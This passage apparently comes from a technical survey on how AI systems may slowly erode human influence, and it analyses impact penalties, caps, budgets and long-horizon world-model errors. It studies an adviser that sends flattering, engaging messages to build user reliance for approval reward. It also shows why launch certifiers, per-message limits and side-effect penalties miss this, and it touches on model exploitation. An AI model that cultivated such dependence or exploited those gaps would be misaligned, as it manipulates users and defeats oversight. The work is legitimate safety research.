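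| AUP in gridworlds, without rollouts | One-step comparison of values discounted at 0.996 | None |
| AUP in SafeLife | One-step comparison of values discounted at 0.97 (about 33 steps); episodes averaging up to about 780 steps | None; learned value network |
| Future-task reward | One further task after the current one; discount 0.99 (about 100 steps), or 0.95 (about 20) for the neural version | Learned, for the outcomes of doing nothing only |
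| Considerate agents | Other agents' expected return after the agent finishes | None; others' value functions given |
| Human power objective, 2025 | Two discount factors, both 0.99 (about 100 steps) | Given |
| Human power objective, 2026 | Two discount factors, values left open; no experiment | Given |

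## Mathematical models of influence lost over many short interactions

A slow loss of human influence would happen over many episodes, and none of the experiments with side-effect penalties covered that many. Mathematical models can do so easily because their builders choose the rates of change instead of measuring them, which is also the models' main weakness.

### A loss of 0.1% per session

Suppose each of the scheduling assistant's daily sessions costs the organisation 0.1% of the human influence it still has. If influence starts at 1, then after five years it is

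$$0.999^{1825} \approx 0.16$$

The staff's choices now settle about a sixth of what they used to settle, and no single day took more than a thousandth.

It is tempting to conclude that a penalty cannot add up amounts this small. It can. Write H_t for influence after session t, and suppose the agent pays a penalty proportional to each session's loss, with weight β and no discounting. The intermediate terms cancel:

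$$\sum_{t=1}^{1825}\beta\,(H_{t-1}-H_t) = \beta\,(H_0 - H_{1825}) \approx 0.84\,\beta$$

An agent that took away the same human influence in one afternoon would receive exactly the same penalty, so the penalty fails for reasons other than the small size of the steps.

Under a moving baseline, the agent's penalty is 0.001β for the first session but only 0.00016β for the last, because by then the organisation has little influence left to lose.

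The penalty also doesn't limit the total loss of influence, because the assistant will accept any loss whose penalty is smaller than the reward. Suppose each session earns the assistant a reward of 0.01, β is 1, and the assistant cannot do the scheduling without reducing the staff's influence. After the penalty, it gains 0.009 on the first day and slightly more on every later day, so it carries on for all five years. If the designer raises β above 10, the assistant does nothing from the first day. With a constant reward, no value of β makes the assistant use up a fifth of the staff's influence and then stop, though an organisation would probably want something closer to that.

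Thresholds make this worse. Suppose the organisation can rebuild its own scheduling only while staff still settle at least half of the decisions. Influence drops below one half in session 693. The agent's penalty for that session is about 0.0005β, practically the same as for the sessions on either side.

A session can also increase the loss in later sessions. Suppose each session raises the rate of loss by a thousandth of its value, because staff who check less get worse at checking. After five years, about half of 1% of the original influence remains, instead of the 16% that would remain at a constant rate. The first session directly removes 0.1% of the influence, and by raising all the later rates it lowers the final figure by roughly another 0.5%. A penalty that compares the organisation just before and just after the session counts only the direct loss. An inaction rollout, in which the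 assistant stays idle, also misses the effect on later rates.

Finally, someone has to estimate each loss. Suppose staff handle 20 proposals a day, and the designer measures influence by the share of proposals they check. When the true share is 80%, one day's figure has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, more than a hundred times the day's loss of 0.08 points. Adding up the daily estimates does not help, because if the errors are independent and stay that large, the sum over 1,825 days has a standard error of about 3.8, while the true total is 0.84. A penalty that counts losses and ignores gains, as relative reachability does, would also add about 0.036 a day from noise alone, more than forty times the real loss.

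The total fall in the share is much easier to measure than the change over any shorter period, provided somebody kept the first month's records. Each month contains about 600 proposals, which gives a standard error under 2 points, and the share falls by more than 80 points between the first month and the last.

### Reliance as something the adviser changes

The constant 0.1% has no mechanism behind it. Adam Oberman of McGill University supplies one in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The AI in this model can only give advice. With probability 1 − ε a person does what they would have done anyway, and with probability ε they do what the message recommends. Reliance then changes from round to round:

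$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance, and δ is the share of reliance that fades each round. This η is unrelated to the tolerance η in the definition of the effective horizon. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for growth.

If every message builds reliance equally, reliance settles where the gain η(1 − ε) equals the loss δε:

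$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{\eta}{\eta+\delta}$$

The scheduling example has η = 0.001 and δ = 0, so reliance reaches 84% after five years and keeps rising. If the staff's habit also fades by a thousandth per session, the resting level is one half, and reliance reaches 49% in five years. If it fades nine times as fast as it grows, reliance never passes 10%. The long-run level of reliance therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the size of the daily step determines only how soon reliance gets there. A forecast needs measurements of both how quickly people come to depend on an assistant and how quickly that dependence fades.

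Oberman then lets the adviser choose. In each round it either answers as helpfully as it can, which builds no reliance, or sends a message that is slightly less useful but more engaging or flattering, which builds reliance at rate η. Its reward is the user's approval:

$$r = q(m) + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

The term q(m) is the approval for the content, which is c lower for a reliance-building message than for a plain answer. The term αε reflects that people who already defer to an adviser question the same answer less and rate it more highly. Oberman assumes this term without deriving it. Without it, the adviser would have no reason to build reliance.

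Building reliance is therefore an investment. The adviser gives up c now and gains αη in the next round, then a slightly smaller amount in each round after that as reliance fades. The discounted gain, starting from zero reliance, is γαη/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting this equal to c gives the *patience threshold*, the discount factor above which the first such message pays for itself:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

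With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold is about 0.909. Above it, the best policy is to send reliance-building messages one after another and then stop, because each message adds less reliance than the one before. The table uses the same values and starts from zero reliance.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Reliance-building messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
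| 0.90 | 10 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 20 rounds | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 459 | 99% |

Patience has the opposite effect in a similar economic model, Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction. As Oberman points out, impatience leads to the habit in that theory, and the consumer does the planning. Here the adviser plans, while the person whose reliance grows makes no choices.

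This is a problem for relative reachability, which uses one discount factor for both the agent's planning and its penalty. A designer who raises that factor to 0.99945, so that the penalty covers the scheduling assistant's five years, also creates an adviser that would gain more reward by pushing reliance above 99%. The reward and the penalty need separate discount factors, and the reward's horizon should be short.

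### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

The length of a session can do the same work as the discount factor. Suppose reliance returns to zero after every τ rounds. A reliance-building message in the first round can then pay off only in the τ − 1 rounds that remain. With γ = 0.95 and the other values as before, its total return is

$$\alpha\eta\sum_{k=1}^{\tau-1}\gamma^k = 0.19\,\big(1-0.95^{\,\tau-1}\big)$$

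This comes to 0.097 for 15 rounds, which is less than the cost of 0.1, and 0.102 for 16 rounds. The optimal adviser therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones. Oberman puts the crossing point at about 15.6 rounds.

In a 16-round session, the adviser benefits from sending only one such message, which raises reliance to 1%. The incentive begins at 16 rounds, but the harm grows gradually as sessions get longer. The limit of 15 rounds is specific to these values of α, c, η and γ. The more useful result is that a finite limit exists, because within that limit an adviser that wants only approval has no reason to make people dependent.

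The scheduling assistant only partly satisfies the condition, because its reset leaves the staff's habits in place, while the reset in the model returns the person's reliance to its starting level. Also, a plain helpful answer builds no reliance in the model, but the assistant in the example builds it by being right, without intention or any special kind of message, so removing the incentive would not change the 0.1% a day. The same happens in Oberman's own illustration, where a driver uses an assistant for directions, stops checking because it is usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone.

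### Why a check at launch gives no bound

Measuring reliance before launch and requiring that no message shift a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance would not constrain the adviser, because every message passes this test at every step. If someone follows advice 5% of the time, no message can shift their behaviour by more than 5%, and if they follow it 60% of the time, none can shift it by more than 60%. The limit therefore rises with reliance, which it was meant to restrain.

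A fixed limit on the effect of each message also fails because an adviser can build reliance by recommending exactly what the person was about to do. Such a message doesn't change what the person does that round, so it stays within any limit. A side-effect penalty also misses this growing reliance if its deviation measure leaves out people's habits.

Oberman proves a more general result. Suppose a certifier looks at reliance at launch and promises that the loss will never exceed some fraction of the maximum. For any fraction below 100%, there is a discount factor at which the optimal adviser causes a larger loss than promised. With the values in the table, the loss exceeds a 90% limit once γ is above about 0.9901. The certifier examines only the messages, the reward weights and the reliance at launch, which is zero. These are the same for the deployments with γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.999, but the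 first ends at 0% and the second at 99%. The certifier therefore can't distinguish the two without considering how long the relationship will last.

This result concerns what a certifier can know and does not show that losses are large in every deployment. A certifier who also knew γ and the other parameters could compute the final reliance directly. For real products, η and α are unknown, and the length of the relationship is often the only parameter a company controls.

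### Caps, resets and what neither can bound

Oberman compares two safeguards that do work, each against a different part of the problem.

A *cap* holds reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. An organisation could impose a rough one by drawing up every tenth calendar without the assistant. If each round's outcome scores between 0 and 1, a cap ε̄ limits the fall in the value that a person can still guarantee for themselves to at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². This bound belongs to the same family as the bounds on prediction error. The most anyone could lose is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε̄ is below 1 − γ, which is 5% for γ = 0.95 and 0.055% for an effective horizon of five years. No useful assistant could operate under a cap like that. The bound covers the worst case, in which one diverted choice spoils every later outcome. In Oberman's simplest example,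 where each round's choice affects only that round, a cap of 5% reduces the value by at most 5%.

A *reset* returns reliance to a starting level after every τ rounds. If τ is short enough, this removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, as in the 15-round case, but it does not limit how far reliance can rise within a session. An adviser persuasive enough to close a fifth of the remaining gap to full reliance each round could reach 96% in 15 rounds. A reset also does little for a trusting user, whose starting level is already high. A cap limits how far reliance can rise, but the adviser still has an incentive to build reliance as long as the cap leaves room for even one message that does so.

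Neither safeguard undoes what has already happened. Suppose an adviser recommends an irreversible step, such as closing a department, every day. With reliance capped at 0.1%, the chance that the step has still not been taken after 1,825 rounds is 0.999 to the power 1,825, the same 16% as before, even though the cap is never exceeded. A reset fails too, because a little reliance builds up within each session, and each session brings another chance of taking the step.

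A person can lose influence without getting worse results. If the adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen, their results are as good as they were without it, but the value they could guarantee if the adviser stopped doing this has fallen by the share ε. Oberman counts this as a loss of power, following the idea in political philosophy that someone who depends on another's goodwill is not free even while the goodwill lasts. Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment is a loss of this kind, and a penalty that compares outcomes would not detect it.

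### Skills that fade with disuse

The model represents reliance as a single number, although people may trust an assistant with calendars but not with hiring. It also omits changes in what people want and people who read the advice but form their own plan. Its most consequential omission is probably the loss of skill. It treats a person's ability to act alone as fixed, so they do as well as ever if the advice stops. Oberman notes that competence declines with disuse, and that neither a cap nor a reset would limit this decline. For example, a reset would make a driver willing to navigate again but would not restore the ability.

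*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the slow loss of human influence with two variables, human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate, D. Capability grows through practice on the tasks that people still do and decays in proportion to delegation. Delegation grows when the AI's capability K exceeds H, and grows faster when other people are delegating too. As long as K is below the top of the human scale, the system has two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Once capability is gone, it does not return by itself, because growth in the model requires some existing capability.

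In these equations, delegation grows whenever K exceeds H. If the AI becomes better than people are at their best, full human capability is no longer a stable outcome, and no starting position protects against its loss. This result assumes that people delegate whenever the AI is better, but many people do not delegate work they enjoy or feel responsible for.

### A model of institutional capacity

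Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies similar reasoning to governments. *Policy myopia* is the habit of attending to visible crises before slower and larger risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information for attention strengthen this habit. Crisis work takes staff and money from prevention, experts leave, and the weakened institution delegates more decisions to AI. Sahoo calls the model a set of differential equations but writes it as a yearly update. With e and a in place of the original δ and α, which have other meanings above, the update is

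$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,\big(1 - e\,D_t - a\,U_t\big)$$

C is the institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations. D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and U is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Below some threshold of C, rebuilding the capacity would cost more than the institution is willing to spend, and Sahoo treats the loss as irreversible. C reaches the threshold in years 15 to 20 in the baseline case, 40 to 50 with slower rates, and 8 to 12 with faster ones.

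| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion from delegation, e | 8% a year | Assumed, from research on outsourcing, privatisation and human checks on AI |
| Loss from disuse, a | 9% a year | Assumed, from research on skill loss and organisational forgetting |
| How delegation responds to capacity | No explicit formula | Assumed to rise as capacity falls |
| Threshold | No number | Assumed to exist |
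| US federal spending on prevention | Down 39% from 2007 to 2024 | Measured, but not used to set any rate |

The two rates come from settings that only loosely resemble the model, such as the privatisation of British prisons, and their units differ. Sahoo cites a finding that people's accuracy in correcting an AI fell by 10–15% a month under sustained reliance, but places it beside an annual rate of 10–15%. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, so taken literally, that evidence supports a much faster decline than the model's.

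Sahoo gives no number for the threshold, so nobody can recompute the dates from the equation. If an institution delegates every decision and never uses its own judgement, its capacity falls by 17% a year, to 6% of its starting level after 15 years and 2% after 20. If it delegates half of its decisions and keeps using its own judgement, it still has 54% after 15 years and 44% after 20. Almost any threshold could therefore correspond to "years 15 to 20", depending on how delegation changes over time, which Sahoo doesn't specify.

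Sahoo draws confidence from the threshold appearing in all three scenarios, with only the timing varying, but the equation guarantees this. The factor in brackets is never above 1, so capacity can never rise, and an institution that keeps delegating will eventually fall below any threshold. A term for training or hiring would allow a resting level above zero, as fading does in Oberman's recursion, and whether the threshold was ever crossed would then depend on the size of that term. Sahoo shows capacity recovering under the most ambitious reform package, which includes protected prevention budgets and decisions reserved for human deliberation, but the equation as written cannot produce that recovery.

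The budget data are the only measurements that test Sahoo's account. In constant 2020 dollars, US prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not return to its old level when the economy recovered. Sahoo reports this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of federal spending, which cannot be right, since total spending ran to trillions of dollars. The percentages probably refer to prevention and emergency spending combined. The decline fits the claim that crises permanently displace prevention, but it also fits ordinary budget politics, and it happened almost entirely before governments delegated decisions to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that the evidence comes from one country and that the rates are uncertain. The year-15-to-20 figure is best read as an illustration of what would happen with annual losses of 8% and 9%, not as a forecast.

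### The objection that nothing interrupts the decline

Each of these models assumes that nothing intervenes once the process starts. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, and quotes one model of AI improving itself that "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He thinks reactions to AI will depend on how people interpret it as much as on what it does. A belief that AI is taking over could change events well before AI takes anything over, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail.

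Jedlička gives several reasons to expect branching paths. Displaced workers organise, as the Hollywood writers did in 2023, and many of them today are skilled professionals who are well placed to do so. People who feel that a freedom is under threat often push back to restore it, which psychologists call *reactance*. Countries also differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China controls both the technology and the public discussion of it. He therefore doubts that a loss of influence would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

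In the reliance recursion, if a scandal or a strike halves the staff's reliance on the scheduling assistant once a year, reliance swings between about 23% and 47% and never reaches the 84% of the undisturbed case. A single halving at the end of the third year leaves it at 68% after five years. A model that omits regular disruption will therefore overstate the loss of influence.

The best reply follows from the same arithmetic. After every shock, reliance starts to climb again at the old rate, so holding it down requires repeated disruptions. The people who cause them need the capacity to act, which Sahoo and *The enrichment paradox* assume is declining. Jedlička's own examples are mixed on this point. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived.

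Late opposition may be little better than none. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026), which is not about AI, simulates forces that destabilise and steady a system. In its worst scenario, the destabilising interactions have strengths of 0.15 to 0.18, the steadying ones have strengths of only 0.02 to 0.03, and all act after a delay of ten time units. The system leaves its stable region early and accelerates away from it. The modellers chose those values to produce a collapse, so the result shows that weak, slow opposition can fail, but not how likely that is.

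Jedlička concedes that a revolt the authorities suppress can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people who depend on AI for their income, or who have grown attached to AI companions, may defend it against critics. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting societies to correct themselves because the surviving ones did. And he allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval.

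His objection is strongest against claims that the loss of influence will become irreversible by a particular date, or that it will be permanent. A model that gives a year for an irreversible threshold needs a reason why nothing would intervene before then, and none of the models above has one. They also don't show that people would lose every realistic means of recovery, which is the test for permanence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. The objection is much weaker against the claim that reliance tends to rise whenever nobody is acting to reduce it, because that claim doesn't require reliance to rise smoothly.

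### Budgets that carry over between episodes

When many small effects add up to a problem, a designer can limit their sum, as AUP did in an early formulation. The designer picks a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and takes its effect as the unit of impact. The agent has a budget of N units for an *epoch*, which might last 100 years. Each action's penalty is divided by the budget and subtracted from a utility that cannot exceed 1, so any plan that would exceed the budget scores worse than doing nothing. Past penalties also count against every later plan that involves acting.

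That last rule limits the total penalty an agent can accumulate by counting past penalties. Otherwise, if pressing a button incurred a penalty of 0.1 and might bring a gain of 0.5, an unlucky agent could keep pressing it forever, because each new plan would ignore the penalties already incurred. Later actions also can't offset earlier penalties, since the penalties are absolute amounts and their sum can't decrease. The versions of AUP that researchers later tested kept no running total.

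The impact count resets to zero when the epoch ends, and the penalty covers less of the future as the end approaches, so the agent has a reason to delay actions with long-term effects until near the end. The budget also still covers only the agent's own abilities, not people's.

More recent proposals keep accounts for groups of agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) does this for fleets of agents that use software tools, with a single account for each party the agents act for. Before an irreversible effect takes place, trusted software charges it to that account, and blocks it if the fleet as a whole would overdraw. Checks on single actions approved every action, yet the total exceeded the risk limit by up to 48 times. With the budget in place, every run that charged its effects correctly stayed within the limit. The budget therefore solves a small version of the accumulation problem,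 provided that each effect is charged the right amount. How to set those amounts is unsolved, particularly for effects that depend on one another.

Lost influence is even harder to price, because current definitions of side effects tend to leave it out. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the side effects of agents over a fixed, finite horizon. An action has a side effect if it changes a designated part of the outside world compared with doing nothing, and if the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. Payments, database entries and sent emails count as side effects, but the agent's reasoning and the text it generates do not. Under this definition, the scheduling assistant would be charged for sending an invitation but not for the habit the invitation reinforces, and an adviser that only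 talks would be charged nothing.

A budget for human influence would need a fixed reference point, such as the share of decisions that staff made on their own in the month before the assistant arrived. Comparing the current level with that point avoids having to estimate each day's tiny loss. If the limit were a 20% loss, the scheduling assistant would reach it after 223 sessions, a little over seven months, when staff still made four fifths of the decisions and could manage without the assistant. The budget would have to cover all assistants combined, because if ten of them each used up a separate 20% allowance, influence would fall to 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11% of its starting level.

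Somebody outside the conversation would also have to enforce the cap, because Oberman's guarantee holds only if the conversation cannot loosen it. But he points out that the people who run an institution's cap use AI themselves. For example, a manager who decides in month seven whether to extend the assistant's allowance has already had seven months of its advice.

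## What theory says about prediction error over long horizons

A budget that compares today's influence with a fixed reference point detects a loss only after it happens. To penalize a proposal for a loss it will cause later, a designer needs five-year rollouts from a world model, and any such model will contain errors. Theoretical results bound how much small errors in next-day predictions can distort long-range ones.

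### The simulation lemma

κ is the share of probability that a world model assigns to the wrong outcomes at each step. If a manager accepts a proposal unchecked half the time and the model predicts 55%, κ is 0.05. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* is the expected discounted total of these rewards, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, limits the gap between the true value V and the model's estimate V̂. Oberman proves a version of it in the supplement to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, using a series of hybrid futures. Hybrid t follows the model for the first t steps and the real world from then on. Hybrid 0 is therefore the real world, and later hybrids come ever closer to the model. Hybrids t and t + 1 differ only at a single step,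 where at most κ of the probability goes astray. That can cost at most the whole remaining future, 1/(1 − γ), and the discount weights the cost by γ^t. Adding up the gaps gives

$$|V-\hat V| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, because a longer future has more steps at which to go wrong and each mistake can affect more of the later reward. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, the effective horizon is ten steps, the bound is 5 and the largest possible value is 10. A 5% error per step can therefore reduce the total by up to half.

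For the scheduling assistant, let each day's reward be the human influence that remains on that day. If the designer wants an effect five years away to carry half the weight of the same effect today, γ must be about 0.9996, which gives an effective horizon of about 2,600 days. As a share of the maximum value, the bound is κ/(1 − γ), which stays under 10% only if κ is below about 0.00004. Estimating the chance of one yes-or-no event near 50% with a standard error of 0.00004 would take records of about 156 million sessions, or five years of data from about 86,000 similar organisations.

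The bound is too pessimistic when errors are large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace another κ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. Each step preserves at least 1 − κ of the overlap. If the model has the rewards right, this gives

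$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\kappa)}$$

and no smaller bound holds in general. For γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, the limit falls from 5 to 3.1. For the scheduling assistant with κ = 0.001, the older bound is 2.6 times the maximum value, which is no limit at all, and the tight one is 72% of the maximum. But the accuracy needed to stay under 10% hardly changes, because the two bounds agree when errors are small.

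Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state worlds to show that the bound is tight. In one, a good state lasts forever. In the other, the good state has a chance κ at each step of turning into a permanent bad state. This chance has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − κ), so the second world has an effective horizon of at most 1/κ steps, however patient the designer is. The bound is the same whichever of the two worlds is the model. A model in which the good state lasts forever misses a small chance of permanent loss at each step, which is the kind of error a designer worried about gradual disempowerment has most reason to fear.

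### Errors that fade, persist or grow

The simulation lemma treats every wrong outcome as equally wrong, although a forecast that staff check 79% of proposals is nearly right if they check 80%. A second family of bounds instead measures the distance between states, using the *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

Let Δ be the largest one-step error and e_h the error after h steps. The next error has two parts, a new mistake of at most Δ and the old error, which the step multiplies by at most L:

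$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_H \le \Delta\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

When L = 1, the bound is HΔ. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound for worlds with random outcomes. The table applies the formula to human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, with Δ = 0.001 and H = 1,825 daily steps.

| L | What happens to an existing error | Bound after five years | When the bound exceeds the whole scale |
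|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Shrinks by at least 1% a day | 0.1 | Never |
| 1 | Can persist | 1.8 | After about 1,000 days |
| 1.01 | Can grow by 1% a day | 7.7 million | After about 240 days |

Prediction error on this scale cannot exceed 1, so bounds of 1.8 and 7.7 million guarantee nothing. When L is above 1, improving the model's accuracy extends the guarantee only slowly. At L = 1.01, a tenfold cut in the one-step error, to 0.0001, extends it from about 240 days to about 460.

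The model also needs an accurate starting point. The bound in *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term equal to L^H times the error in the initial state. If L is 0.99, an error in estimating the staff's present habits soon stops mattering, but if L is 1.01, the error can grow by a factor of 77 million in five years.

All these figures are worst cases. L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between any two states, and most pairs may be stretched much less. In a gridworld that Asadi and colleagues describe, L is 2, so the bound doubles with every step even though the agent only moves one square at a time. Errors can also offset one another. If the daily errors were independent, averaged zero and had a typical size of 0.001, the typical error at L = 1 would be about 0.04 after five years instead of 1.8.

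Errors about a slow trend tend to add up because they point the same way every day. Suppose the organisation loses 0.1% of its remaining influence per daily session, and a model predicts no change. The model's prediction for the next day is never wrong by more than 0.001. But its prediction for five years ahead is still full influence, when only 0.16 will remain, an error of 0.84. The real process has L = 0.999, for which the bound is also 0.84, so this model reaches the worst case exactly. A one-step error is reassuring here only if it is much smaller than the daily change the designer wants to detect.

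The bounds may even be too optimistic in one respect. The proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) makes explicit that Δ must hold for every state and action the rollouts visit. A designer can measure the error only on recorded states, and a five-year rollout may reach levels of reliance that no organisation in the data has reached.

Whether an organisation's L is above or below 1 is an empirical question. In Oberman's reliance recursion with a constant rate of growth, L is below 1 because people who already rely heavily on advice have less room to rely on it more. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) shows that, in general, the effect of repeated errors levels off when L is below 1. A system with a tipping point, such as the delegation model in *The enrichment paradox*, must have L above 1 near that point, since two almost identical starting positions lead to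 opposite outcomes. Forecasts are therefore least reliable near the tipping point, where a warning would be most useful.

One way designers have tried to stop the growth is to train a model with a small constant, since Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound holds with L as the smaller of the world's constant and the model's. But forcing the model to be smooth can raise Δ. Suppose the world moves two states, a distance d apart, 1% further apart in a step, while the model moves them 1% closer together. The model must then be wrong by at least 0.01d about one of them, so Δ is at least 0.01d. With L = 0.99, the long-run bound is 100Δ, which is at least d, so the bound allows an error as large as the distance between the two states.

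*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a model that predicts the change in the state at each step. Layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals, limits the size of that change, so an imagined state can drift from its starting point at most in proportion to the number of steps. This stops rollouts from reaching absurd values, but a rollout with sensible values can still be wrong.

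Another option is to predict the distant state directly, with no steps in between. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) finds that this can give a tighter bound over long horizons when L is above 1, because it avoids repeated amplification, but the model has to learn a much harder prediction. For the scheduling assistant, the training data would have to come from organisations that somebody had already observed for five years.

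### Why a less accurate model favours a shorter plan

An agent may do better by ignoring long-horizon predictions if they are unreliable. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors. The first, γ_eval, is part of the problem and is used to measure a policy's true performance. The agent plans with the second, γ, which the designer can set lower.

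Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner fits the accidents of a small data set. With γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and near γ = 1 almost any policy could be. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore has more policies that could look best only because of errors in the estimated model.

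Suppose the agent has seen each action in each state n times. For rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future and shrinks as γ rises. The second is the cost of trusting an imperfect model and grows with γ. The best γ is usually somewhere in between, and it rises with more data.

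Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The agent estimated each world using 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. Planning with a γ below 0.99 often gave better results, and the best γ rose as the amount of data increased.

More recent agents show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of trained agents on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting.

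Short plans work well for control because the agent observes the real world after every step and plans again, which removes the accumulated prediction error. A penalty for distant effects cannot be corrected this way, because the designer has to set it today and can only observe the effects when they occur, which might be five years later.

Jiang and colleagues' bound makes it hard to find a planning horizon that keeps both error terms small. If the designer cares about effects at γ_eval = 0.9996 but plans with γ = 0.99, the first term alone is 96% of the maximum value. If the designer plans with the full horizon, keeping the second term under 10% of the maximum takes about 19 billion observations of every action in every state, even in a world with 10 states and 2 actions, at p = 0.05. This is a worst-case figure, and real problems may need far less data. But the designer of a penalty cannot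 simply follow the advice to shorten the horizon, because a shorter horizon leaves out the effect that the penalty was meant to catch.

### Errors in a difference between two rollouts

A penalty depends on the difference between two forecasts, one with the proposal and one without. This difference can be much more accurate than either forecast, so the penalty does not require an accurate forecast of the organisation in five years. If the model overestimates how fast the organisation will grow, both forecasts include the same extra meetings, which cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other.

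Errors cancel in this way only if they do not depend on the action or on anything the action changes. Suppose a proposal lowers influence by 0.001 today and 99.9% of that gap remains each day. After five years the gap is 0.00016. A model that assumes 99.8% remains each day predicts a gap of 0.000026, about six times too small, although its prediction after one day is off by only 0.1%.

The most worrying errors affect the two rollouts differently. If the model underestimates how quickly use builds reliance, the mistake appears only in the rollout in which staff keep using the assistant. The rollout in which the assistant is idle has a different weakness, because once the assistant has been at work for two years, nobody has recent data on how the organisation runs without it.

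Random variation adds a second problem. Suppose that influence after five years varies between rollouts with a standard deviation σ of 0.3, and that the proposal's true effect, d, is 0.001. To detect the effect in 80% of attempts, at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}$$

rollouts with the proposal and as many without it. At 1,825 steps each, that is about 5 billion predicted days to price one proposal.

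The usual remedy is to run the rollouts in pairs and give both members of a pair the same random events, such as the same illnesses and cancelled meetings. If the two outcomes have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ, which reduces it to about 14,000 at ρ = 0.99. Pairing stops helping in the kind of chaotic environment that worries Lindner and colleagues, because the same cancellation soon has a different effect in each rollout. If distances grow by 1% a day, a gap of 0.001 can grow to the full width of the scale in about 700 days, so the paired outcomes are nearly unrelated well before the five years end. The average effect is still meaningful, but the designer again needs close to 1.4 million rollouts to estimate it.

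An effect 30 times as large takes 1/900 as many rollouts to estimate, or about 1,600 with the proposals and 1,600 without. If the assistant's whole five years of work removes 0.84 of the organisation's influence, a handful of rollouts would be enough to detect it. Estimating the effect of a policy over months or years is therefore much easier than estimating the effect of one proposal, but a penalty based on the larger effect no longer indicates which proposals to avoid.

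More rollouts do not remove the model's errors. With 1.4 million rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0004. But if the model's errors shift the difference by 0.002 in the assistant's favour, the average will settle on a gain of 0.001 when the true difference is a loss of 0.001. Errors in the two rollouts can add up where they do not cancel. For the simulation lemma to guarantee that the estimated difference is within 0.001 of the truth, as a share of the maximum value, κ would have to be below about 0.0000002.

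### How an agent finds its model's errors

An agent that uses a flawed model to choose its behaviour will tend to choose behaviour that the model overrates. Suppose that 1,000 scheduling policies are equally good in reality and that the model's scores for them contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent will pick the highest-scoring policy, which will look about 0.03 better than it is. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, though it results from the search for high scores and requires no intent.

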